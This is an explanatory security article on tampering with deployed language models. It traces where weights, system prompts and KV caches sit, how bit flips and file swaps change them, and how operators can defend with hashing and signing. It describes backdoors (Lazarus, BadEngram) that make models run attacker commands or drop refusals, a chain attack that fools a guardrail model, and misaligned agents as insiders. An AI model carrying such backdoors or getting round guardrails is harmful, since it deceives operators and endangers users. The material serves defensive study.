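# Physical and network attacks that manipulate AI model weights and system prompts

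## Where weights and system prompts are kept and how they reach the chip

A large language model is a program that continues text, computing each new piece from its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned in training. The operator, the company or person who runs the model for users, usually also writes a system prompt, a text placed before every user's message to set the model's role, rules and limits. The model's behaviour depends on both the weights and the system prompt, which are stored as ordinary data, such as files on a disk, rows in a database or electrical charges in a memory chip. Someone with enough access to the machines or the network can therefore change how a model behaves after its developers have finished training and testing it.

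Such a change violates integrity, the property that nobody has changed data without authority. This is separate from confidentiality, the property that nobody has read the data without authority. An operator who serves openly published weights does not need to keep them confidential but still needs integrity, because an altered copy could give wrong answers, ignore a safety rule or carry a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change that leaves the model's behavior normal until a particular input, called the trigger, appears.

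Evidence about these attacks varies considerably in strength. Most of it comes from laboratories, where researchers attack equipment they control, and some comes from weaknesses found in systems already in use. Neither can substitute for a third kind of evidence, confirmed tampering with a real deployment. A laboratory result shows that a mechanism works under stated conditions, but not whether anyone has used it.

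### The parts of the server

An inference server is the machine and software that load a model and answer requests. Its processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the serving software, using host memory, the main memory on the server's board. The heavy arithmetic runs on a GPU, a chip with thousands of small units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The GPU has its own memory, and the weights normally must be there for it to use them quickly.

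GPU memory comes in two common forms. GDDR consists of separate memory chips around the GPU on the card, and is usual in workstation cards and cheaper server cards. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the GPU. The largest data-centre GPUs use HBM because it moves data faster. Both are types of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge and loses its contents when the power goes off. DRAM can be subject to Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory cells changes bits in nearby rows.

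Firmware is low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system. The mainboard, the GPU, the disks and the network card each have their own, normally stored in permanent memory on the device. Altered firmware can therefore survive a restart and even a fresh installation of the operating system.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board that administrators use to manage it remotely. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says BMCs operate separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down, so locking down the operating system does not lock down the BMC. iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* quotes guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency, which warns that BMC firmware "has access to all resources of the server-class platform on which it resides".

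A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. DPUs are common in AI data centres, where operators use them to take network, storage and security work off the main processor. Prompts and weight files can then pass through the DPU on their way into the server.

Disks, network cards and GPUs use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. Copying a large model would otherwise be very slow. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach by DMA, using tables that the operating system sets up. If an administrator leaves the IOMMU off or configures it loosely, a compromised device may be able to write to memory it has no need to access.

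### From the publisher to GPU memory

When training ends, the publisher saves the weights in checkpoint files and uploads them to a registry, a storage service for models. The upload also includes a configuration file that describes the model's architecture and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model works on. Hugging Face runs the best-known public registry, and many companies run their own. People with access to the publisher's account, automated build programs that hold its access keys, and the registry's administrators can normally change the files there. If a file is changed, every server that downloads the model gets the changed version until somebody replaces it. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to the files so that recipients can check for such changes.

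The weights are then stored on a disk, either in the server or in shared storage. System administrators, the account that downloads models and any program with administrator rights can write to it. A changed file survives every restart. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that even in systems built to load weights quickly, each server receives and holds its own copy. A change on one local disk therefore affects only that server, and the other copies can be used for comparison. If the servers shared a single copy, a change would affect all of them and leave no other server's copy to compare it with.

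*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) traces what happens when vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, starts up. vLLM first fetches the configuration and tokenizer details from a local folder or a remote registry such as Hugging Face. It then builds the empty structure of the model and transfers the weights from the checkpoint files into GPU memory. A deployment that looks up files remotely at each start therefore depends on the state of the registry at that moment, even if someone carefully checked the model earlier.

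The weights pass through host memory on their way to the GPU. In the common loading path that *UMLoad* (2026) describes, the operating system reads the weight file into its page cache, an area of host memory for file data, and the serving program copies the weights from there to the GPU, sometimes through another buffer. The operating system can write to the page cache, and so can any device whose DMA permissions cover it. Ordinary programs can change a cached file only if they have permission to write to that file.

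When a program modifies the weight file in the usual way, the operating system marks the affected page in the page cache as modified and later writes it back to disk. A bit flip inside the memory chip leaves the page unmarked, so the file on disk stays correct while the cached copy stays wrong until the operating system discards it. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes a laboratory attack on a small image-recognition network that flipped bits of the weight file while it was in the page cache.

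Restarting the serving program may not fix altered weights. Kabakibo and colleagues ran their loading tests with a warm cache, so the program read the checkpoint files from host memory instead of the disk. A program that restarts under those conditions could load the same altered copy again. Rebooting the machine empties the page cache and forces a new read from disk. Services that keep whole models in host memory to save time could also reload an altered copy. *InstantInfer* (2026) mentions this practice and notes that host memory may be too small to hold every model.

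In the last step, the serving program reserves GPU memory and copies the weights into it. The serving program, the GPU's driver and firmware, and devices with DMA access to GPU memory can write to that memory. A co-tenant, another customer running programs on the same machine or chip, normally cannot, because the driver and the GPU's memory management give each program its own area. The platform owner can usually bypass this separation. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, note that a cloud provider or an administrator of hosted hardware may control privileged software such as device drivers and may also have physical access. Confidential computing, which runs a workload in hardware-isolated, encrypted memory, aims to prevent the platform owner from bypassing the separation.

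A change to the weights in GPU memory affects every request that uses them until the program reloads the model from an unaltered copy. *Tangram* (2025), a research system for faster starts, keeps weights in GPU memory after a model stops so that the next start can skip copying them. In a design like that, altered weights may remain after a restart.

### From the operator's text to the KV cache

Developers may keep system prompts in application code or in a shared store. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* advises keeping production prompts in application code, where changes go through code review, tests and the normal deployment process. OpenAI had also offered stored prompt objects, but scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026. In Red Hat's *Reusable system instructions*, team members save system instructions as versioned prompts in a project and load them into new sessions.

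The automated build system and developers with commit rights can write to a code repository. Administrators and any application account with write permission can edit a prompt database. Changes in either place survive a restart. A repository change must be deployed before it reaches users. If an application reads its prompt from a database on each request, however, it picks up an edit immediately, with no review unless someone has added a review step.

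The application then loads the prompt, fills in details such as the date, and sends it to the inference server with the user's message. The application and the machine's administrators can alter the text while it is in the application's memory. A proxy on the network path can alter it in transit if the proxy decrypts the traffic. Changes made by an altered program, configuration or proxy continue as long as it remains in place. Restarting the application clears a change that existed only in its memory, because the application reads the stored prompt again.

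The operator's text may not come first in the model's input. OpenAI says its own service puts a hidden OpenAI system message first, followed by tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. Customers of a hosted model therefore depend on instructions that they cannot see or compare with an earlier version.

A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, and has no separate channel for rules. The server therefore uses a chat template to turn the labelled messages, including the system prompt, into that sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, the template is a small piece of code stored with the tokenizer, and the example in Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* reads it from a configuration file in the model's own repository. Somebody who can write to the model's folder may therefore be able to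 alter the instructions the model receives without changing the weights or the stored prompt. An altered template survives a restart because it is a file on disk.

As the model processes the prompt, it computes arrays of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. The KV cache stores them so that the GPU need not compute them again for every new token. Many servers also reuse them between requests. *Mirage* (2026) explains that two requests can share these results only up to the first point where they differ, because the numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it. A system prompt that opens thousands of requests is therefore well suited to reuse.

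From then on the prompt exists in two forms, as text in the operator's store and as numbers in GPU memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes how vLLM handles the numbers. It divides them into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps one physical copy of each shared block for all the requests that use it. By convention, vLLM does not overwrite a finished block, but neither the hardware nor the operating system enforces this. vLLM finds a block using a fingerprint computed from the tokens. The fingerprint does not cover the stored numbers, so a block with altered numbers would still match, and sending the same correct text again would reuse the damaged copy.

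How hard it is to write to the cache depends partly on which routes one counts. *HijackKV* (2026) treats this kind of caching as secure on the ground that an attacker would need system-level privileges to modify the cache directly. Yamamoto and Matsuura consider a co-tenant who causes bit flips in the memory hardware and so needs no special software privileges. Their evidence is weaker than a working attack, since they changed the bits in software and state that nobody has yet demonstrated reaching a chosen block by Rowhammer.

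Restarting the serving program normally discards a cache that exists only in GPU memory. While the program runs, it may keep a frequently used block indefinitely, though commercial services set their own limits. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, an in-memory entry typically lasts for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and at most one hour after its last use. Microsoft's extended option can move the cached numbers to storage local to the GPU machine and keep them for up to 24 hours. According to *KV cache*, a set of engineering notes, OpenAI's equivalent storage is solid-state drives inside the server. Data on a drive can outlast a restart, but whether a restarted service would use it again depends on the software.

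### How a weight looks in memory

Many models store each weight in 16 bits, using one of two formats. Both work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent (the size of the number), and the rest, the mantissa, give its precise value. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16 has 8 and 7, which buys a much wider range at the cost of precision. For ordinary values the rule is:

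value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa / 2^k)

Here k is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset, 15 in FP16 and 127 in BF16, that allows for negative powers of two. The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 14 in FP16 (binary 01110) and 126 in BF16 (binary 01111110), with a mantissa of zero. Inverting a single bit of it gives these results:

| Bit inverted in 0.5 | Result in FP16 | Result in BF16 |
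|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 | about 0.5039 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The last row shows the effect of setting the top exponent bit. In FP16, this adds 16 to the stored exponent, which goes from 14 to 30, and the number becomes 2^15. In BF16, it adds 128, so the exponent goes from 126 to 254 and the number becomes 2^127. Most weights in a language model are well below 1 in size, so flipping this bit would cause a similar jump in most of them. In a weight of 2 or more, the bit is already set, and flipping it shrinks the number to nearly zero.

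Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment fits this arithmetic, although they flipped bits in cached BF16 values rather than in weights. Across 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, flips in the top exponent bit caused roughly 72% of the collapses into incoherent or repetitive text, and flips in the next three exponent bits caused the rest. Flips in the sign or mantissa never caused a collapse, but some changed the answer while leaving it fluent, which an operator would find harder to notice.

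Operators often compress weights further, to 8-bit whole numbers between −128 and 127. Flipping the top bit changes the stored number by 128, and flipping the lowest bit changes it by one. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference between high and low bits. A single flip cannot turn such a number into 10^38, but it can still greatly change the scaling factors that accompany compressed weights, because these are usually floating-point numbers.

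### Two very different targets

The system prompt in Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests was 337 characters long. Production prompts can run to many pages, but people can still read them, and an attacker with write access needs only ordinary language to reverse a rule. This readability also helps defenders, because a reviewer who compares the old and new versions can usually tell what an edit is meant to do. OpenAI recommends using the history in a code repository to compare prompt changes and roll them back.

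Kabakibo and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, small by current standards, whose weights take up about 3.6 gigabytes in FP16, or nearly 29 billion bits. An attacker who wants a particular effect has to work out which bits to change, and someone who looks at the altered numbers afterwards can't tell what the change was meant to do. Software can easily detect even a single changed bit by comparing the data with a trusted copy or its cryptographic fingerprint. But checking the file on disk doesn't detect changes to the copy in GPU memory, which is the one used to produce answers.

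## Working out who could change them

Who can reach the weights and the prompt depends on the deployment. Suppose, for example, that a hospital runs a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, whose publisher lets anyone download the weights. In BF16, the weights take up 140 GB, too much for a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The hospital rents GPU servers from a cloud company and downloads the weights from a public registry. The hospital's own application stores the system prompt and adds it to every request. Staff use the model to draft discharge letters, and patients ask it questions through the hospital's website. The system prompt contains instructions never to suggest changing a dose and to send anyone with urgent symptoms to the emergency department.

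### Six questions about each attacker

1. What access do they start with? A patient can send messages, while an administrator can log in to the server.
2. What must they still break? This could be a password, an approval step, the separation between programs in memory or a locked door. Sometimes the answer is nothing.
3. Can they alter the weights, the system prompt or both?
4. How precisely? Someone who replaces a file chooses every number in it. Someone who causes memory faults may change only a few bits, and not always the ones they wanted.
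5. How long does the change last, and what would clear it?
6. What trace do they leave, and who can see it? A log is of little use if the intruder can edit it, or if only the cloud company can read it.

The table applies these questions to the hospital. Its entries are based on what each position permits and don't estimate how often anyone attacks from there.

| Attacker | Starts with | Must still break | Could alter | Precision | Lasts until | Trace |
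|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Sending messages | A flaw in the application or serving software | Prompt; weights only after gaining control of a GPU server | Any wording, if the flaw gives write access | Someone restores the stored text | Request and database logs |
| Co-tenant | Running programs on the same machine or chip | Memory separation, for example by Rowhammer | Weights or cached prompt in memory | A few bits | The server reloads the weights or discards the cache | Perhaps only memory-error reports |
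| Intruder on the management network | A connection to the BMCs | A BMC password or firmware flaw | Both, where that server handles both | Exact, after taking over the server | Someone replaces the files and any altered firmware | BMC and network logs, which the intruder may be able to edit |
| Employee with deployment rights | Permission to replace files and prompts | Approval rules, if there are any | Both | Exact | Someone rolls the change back | An entry in the deployment log |
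| Cloud operator | Control of the host, its drivers and its hardware | Little, without confidential computing | Both | Exact | The operator stops; they can repeat it after a restart | Often nothing in the hospital's own logs |
| Person at the server | Disks, ports and circuit boards | Locks, disk encryption, start-up checks | Both, where that server handles both | Exact for a swapped disk, coarse for induced faults | Someone removes the disk or device, or reloads memory | Door records, cameras, unexplained downtime |
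| Supplier of files or chips | Making what the hospital installs | Checks on delivery | Files: weights and chat template. Chips: possibly both | Exact for files, limited for chips designed in advance | Someone replaces the part or file | A mismatch with an independent copy; little for a chip |

Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 survey of threats to AI systems also sorts attackers by the access they start with. Its four tiers, from weakest to strongest, are remote use, administrator-level control of software, access to hardware through programs on the same machine, and physical access. That order can mislead someone concerned about tampering, because it ranks a co-tenant, who only runs programs on the same machine, above an administrator. An administrator can write an exact change to a file, while a co-tenant has to produce that change through memory faults.

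The rows describe positions, and one attacker may hold several of them. For example, an intelligence service might recruit an employee or break into a supplier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider nation-states the group most likely to tamper with AI systems, and insiders moderately likely to do so. They also count misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A hospital that lets an AI agent deploy software should therefore assess the agent in the employee's row.

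Confirmed tampering is easiest to find for prompts. In 2025, xAI acknowledged that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorization. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real attack on a model's behaviour, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. That attack poisoned training data, so it is not evidence that anyone has altered the weights of a finished model.

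### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to ruin the model's accuracy, which an attacker can do without knowing what any particular weight does. In a BF16 file, one bit in every 16 is a top exponent bit, so flipping bits at random will soon make a weight enormous.

Steering particular answers is harder. Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's model to recommend one company's drug and otherwise behave as before. They have to know which weights influence that recommendation, and how far each can change before other answers get worse. In practice, they work this out on a copy of the model by calculating how changes affect the chosen answer and then testing the result. They must also be able to change the exact weights they planned to, which is a serious obstacle for a co-tenant but no obstacle for someone who can replace the file.

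Secret weights make the first part of this difficult. The hospital's weights are public, so an attacker can download the same 140 GB and experiment for months without touching a hospital machine. If the hospital had trained the model further on private data, the public copy would match it less closely but would probably still be useful to the attacker.

An attacker who wants to remove refusals has to weaken them while keeping the model fluent. The attacker can delete the hospital's rule about doses by editing the system prompt, but refusals learned in training remain in the weights. Creating a backdoor is harder still, because the altered model also has to pass ordinary tests.

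Banerjee and Aarne call the first aim sabotage and use "subversion" for changes that make a model serve the attacker. They consider subversion harder to detect, because performance tests can reveal when a model has simply got worse. They worry about subversion through model swaps, in which an attacker trains an altered model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. This requires write access to the files but no precise changes to memory. They add that a swapped system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. At the hospital, an attacker who had already planted altered weights could activate the backdoor for every patient by adding a few words to the prompt.

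They worry less about direct edits to weights, because setting weights to zero or adding random noise leaves obvious signs. Their reasoning suits a developer who has saved copies and test results from throughout training. The hospital has neither, and a few chosen bit flips might not produce rows of zeros or lower quality overall. To detect them, the hospital would have to compare the running weights with a trusted copy.

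### RAND's security levels and what they leave out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for this kind of protection. It defines five categories of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
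|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted transfer of weights, logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, comparison of systems with a known good configuration |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
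| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each category of attacker. RAND then placed each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024.

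The scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. RAND calls integrity important but leaves it out of the study. It also sees no value in securing particular copies of a model the developer has already made public. This is right about secrecy, but it would be dangerous advice for the hospital if applied to integrity.

Much of the scale still applies to tampering, because a thief and a tamperer both have to get in. Access control, guarded buildings, supplier checks and programmes against insider threats therefore work against both. Requiring a second person's approval is especially relevant to the employee in the table, since it may be the only control that employee has to get past. But RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so a hospital that met it could still be vulnerable to that employee.

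Measures against theft that rely on a model's size work poorly against tampering. A thief must move a lot of data out, terabytes for the largest models, and a limit on outgoing traffic can make that slow and easy to notice. A tamperer at the hospital may need to send in only one sentence. Each spare copy of the model gives a thief another target, but a separately guarded copy also lets the hospital check for changes and restore the original.

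Banerjee and Aarne state that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework. They propose some parts of one, including regularly comparing the model in service with a reference fingerprint, requiring several people to approve a model before it goes live, and logging who approved it. They note that this comparison is much harder during training, when the weights keep changing. It is easier for the hospital, because its finished weights should never change between planned updates.

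*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an integrity standard at the top security level. It extends SL5 to integrity and availability, and its requirements for buildings depend on whether an organisation fears only theft or also sabotage. It also requires AI chips that reject unsigned firmware, run only signed code, and can block the host computer from accessing their memory. These rules would help against several of the attacks in the table. However, the draft is meant for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and faces attack operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, so a hospital could hardly comply with it, though it can borrow ideas from it.

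Other recent work still focuses mostly on secrecy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to research know-how, again to prevent disclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold weights, mostly because stolen weights are valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That finding does not establish whether tampering has occurred, since tampering may leave the original file where it was.

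### How routes combine

An attacker who starts in a weak row of the table can move to a stronger one. The survey by Banerjee and colleagues gives an example in which a malicious message triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine access the same memory rows repeatedly, and the resulting Rowhammer bit flips change the weights. The researchers did not test this chain of attacks.

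Some of the same researchers extended the idea in *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a remote attacker, a privileged attacker who controls some of the software, and a hardware attacker. A remote attacker may use a software flaw to become a privileged one. They may then break out of their assigned part of the machine and gain access to the precise timers that some hardware attacks need.

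Their main case study concerns a chain of three models. The first rewrites the user's request, the second (the guardrail) blocks harmful requests, and the third writes the answer. The attacker first uses a code-injection bug to crash the rewriting model. The system treats rewriting as optional, so it continues without that step. The attacker then flips bits in the guardrail's copy of the request to make it look harmless. The answering model has its own, unaltered copy, which includes text designed to overcome its refusals.

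The researchers compared three ways of misleading the guardrail. Changing the token for a telltale word worked for 82% of requests, making the guardrail ignore that word worked for 72%, and greatly increasing the weight it gave to a random word worked for 94%. The last method is the least demanding because the attacker does not need to find the telltale word. For the final step, the researchers found text that overcame the answering model's refusals for about 82% of requests.

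The paper's overall success rates, from 0.57 to 0.77, are products of the probabilities of individual steps. For the first method, the calculation is 0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.65, where 0.973 is a bit-flip probability from earlier work on a Rowhammer attack called Phoenix. Nobody measured the success rate of the whole chain on real hardware. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and omits the chance that the attacker fails to crash the first model or to get a program onto the right machine. The attack changes neither weights nor a system prompt, so it is relevant to tampering with those only by analogy, as an example of how a fault in one component's memory can defeat a check that every other component relies on.

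The evidence for the software flaws is stronger, since many are published bugs in widely used programs. The *Cascade* paper cites one in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, that let a crafted message alter a database. The researchers were considering a database of reference documents, but a similar flaw could let a patient rewrite the hospital's rule about doses, without any hardware fault, if the system prompt were kept in a database that the same application account could edit. The paper also lists bugs that let a program write outside its own area of memory, which can have the same effect as a bit flip.

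So the hospital has to ask the six questions again after each step an attacker might take. If a patient gains control of the application, they have its permissions, and the hospital must then check whether those include writing to the prompt store or logging in to the GPU servers. Renting whole machines would remove the co-tenant from the table, but it would not stop a chain like the survey's, in which the hospital's own software does the hammering.

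## Protecting weight files in storage and transfer

Replacing the hospital's model files gives an attacker more control than any other way of changing the model. The attacker can prepare and test the altered weights on their own machine for as long as they like. They then need write access only once, at any point between the publisher and the GPU server, because an altered file survives restarts.

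### How an altered file replaces the genuine one

A change in the public registry reaches the most people. Someone who steals the publisher's password or upload key can release a new version under the trusted name. An intruder in the publisher's build system can do the same without stealing anyone's password. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that attackers could gain the access they need through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. So models that a company trains for itself are also at risk.

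Organisations often store weights in a bucket, a cloud storage area whose owner decides which accounts can read and write files. Loose permissions may let a web application or a former contractor overwrite a model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BadEngram* that some new model designs add to this problem. These models keep part of what they have learned in large lookup tables, which operators can store apart from the main weights, update often and guard less strictly.

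Many operators never download the publisher's own file. Quantizing the hospital's model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, would shrink it from 140 GB to about 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, small enough to fit on a single GPU. If the publisher doesn't offer a quantized copy, the hospital may download a stranger's from the same registry. Quantizing changes nearly every number in the file, so the copy can't match the publisher's fingerprint, and the hospital has no quick way to tell rounding from tampering. The hospital would do better to quantize the publisher's file itself.

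Weight files are harder for an attacker to alter in transit over the network because the large registries encrypt downloads and prove their identity to the downloading program. The attacker's best chance is a less secure point along the path, such as a mirror site that republishes models or a company proxy that decrypts traffic and keeps copies of large files.

### Malicious code and changed weights

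The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to its code, two kinds of tampering that reports of "malicious models" often mix. Many model files use Pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warn that attackers have hidden malware in such files. The malware runs before the model answers any questions, and the model's answers may be normal.

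Altered weights contain no code, so a malware scanner finds only numbers. The harm appears later, in what the model writes. Altered weights can still lead to the same result as malicious code hidden in a weight file when the model runs an agent, a program that carries out the commands the model writes. The weights can make the model write an attacker's command, which the agent then executes.

### What small edits have achieved

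Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe Lazarus, a way to plant such a command by rewriting a few neurons. A neuron here is one unit in the layers that process each token separately, and it has three sets of weights, g, u and d. If the vector h describes the model's state at the current token, the neuron adds the following to that state:

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

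The weights in g and u determine how strongly the neuron responds, and those in d determine what it adds. The silu function works like a soft switch, turning an input of −10 into about −0.0005 and an input of 10 into almost 10. The researchers searched the last of these layers for dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They rewrote g and u so that a neuron responds only after the trigger has appeared, and d so that its output pushes one chosen token to the top of the predictions. Each neuron produces one token, and a chain of them produces a command.

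Editing seven neurons was enough to make Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for working in a computer terminal, respond to a trigger with a specific command, in this case a harmless test phrase. The researchers fitted the edits on 23 recorded sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. In testing, the edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 sessions without it. The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba. Editing six of its neurons worked in 51% of triggered sessions after fitting on 23 examples, and in 83.7% after fitting on about 2,400.

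These rates come from replaying recorded sessions and checking the model's predictions, so they don't show how often an agent running on its own would issue and execute the command. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes one complete demonstration, in which a Microsoft researcher changed ten neurons in the same 8B model and told the agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent next issued a command to download and run an outside script.

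An attacker who changes ten neurons sets more than 100,000 weights to exact values, because each neuron has three sets of about 4,000 weights. This is easy for anyone who can write to the file, but an attacker who creates a backdoor by flipping bits in memory has to do it with far fewer changes.

BadEngram, the attack by Fogel and colleagues, uses the lookup tables mentioned above. In models with these tables, short runs of tokens select stored values, and a gate controls how strongly the values affect the model's state. The researchers left the table unchanged and retrained only the weights that transform and gate its values. They changed 32.8 million of the 176 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019%. They wanted to switch off refusals, so they measured how often the model gave real help with harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They trained a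 separate altered copy for each set.

| Experiment | Model and change | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | Nemotron-Terminal-8B, 7 neurons | At least 98.8% | 0% | Slight shift in predicted words |
| Lazarus | Qwen3.6-27B, 6 neurons | 83.7% | 0% | 37 of 88 terminal tasks solved, against 41 before |
| BadEngram, HarmBench | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 0.019% of parameters | 47.8% | 0.9% | No separate test on harmless questions |
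| BadEngram, AdvBench | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 0.019% of parameters | 64.0% | 0.0% | 84% correct on 100 factual questions, against 87% before |

BadEngram used small test sets, with 115 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, and wrapped every request in text designed to get past refusals. The wrapping does not explain the result, because the unaltered model complied with at most 3.5% of the requests. A person who reviewed the triggered answers disagreed with the automated judge in two of 165 cases. The paper's claim that its attack needs less access than earlier ones is weaker. It may hold where an operator stores the tables separately, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores the targeted weights in its ordinary checkpoint files, and anyone who can rewrite those files could also change the rest of the model.

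An attacker with that access does not need to keep the change small. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for letting a model work on code in a terminal, it disclosed a project's credentials when its input contained the backdoor's trigger. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but the article doesn't report how often it succeeds.

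Other demonstrations suggest that these attacks require few resources. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten training examples to make an open model write code that attackers could exploit. It took about an hour and cost under $100. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five models, using one small round of extra training for each. The attacks may also be starting to require less skill, as Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026.

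### Tampered models in public registries

Attackers have put malicious models on public registries. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* cites models on Hugging Face with a manipulated Pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. This malware would have worked whatever the weights contained.

Researchers uploaded the best-known models with altered behaviour. In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to state a chosen falsehood and put it on Hugging Face as a proof of concept called PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. On the same site, sshh12, who wrote *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, published BadSeek, a copy of a Qwen coding model with changes only in its first layer, and openly described it as backdoored.

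There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker replacing a genuine model in a registry with one whose weights had been altered to change its behaviour. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus either. This is weak reassurance, because few operators compare their weights with an original and a backdoored model does nothing unusual until its trigger appears. Malware is easier to detect because it opens network connections that security software can notice.

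### Building up the defence

The hospital should start with a file format that cannot run code. The common Safetensors format holds the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. This removes the Pickle problem but does not prevent someone from altering the weights. Fogel and colleagues, for example, stored their backdoor in GGUF, a format for numbers and descriptive data. The hospital should also refuse Python code that comes with a model unless someone has reviewed it, because some loading programs will run that code if the operator allows it.

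Next, the hospital should pin the version, which means requesting one exact revision of the model by its identifier. A model's name in a registry normally points to the newest upload, so a server that downloads by name will accept whatever a thief has just published. Later uploads don't affect a pinned download, but pinning can't help if the chosen revision was already bad.

A cryptographic hash lets the hospital check that it received the same bytes as everyone else who has that revision. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The check therefore detects BadEngram's 0.019% change as reliably as it would detect a completely different model. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the hospital's 140 GB takes under two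 and a half minutes.

The list of hashes has to cover every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, which an attacker can use to alter the model's instructions. It also has to cover all of the weights. Fogel and colleagues built a small model for study, and their attack on it still worked 90.3% of the time with every entry in the lookup tables unchanged, so a check of the tables alone would have missed the attack.

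An intruder who can replace a file in the registry can often replace the hash beside it. The publisher can guard against this by signing the list of hashes with a private key. The hospital then uses the matching public key to check that the list came from the publisher and that nobody has changed it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool that signs models this way. A publisher can sign with its own key or through Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to an account, such as a company login.

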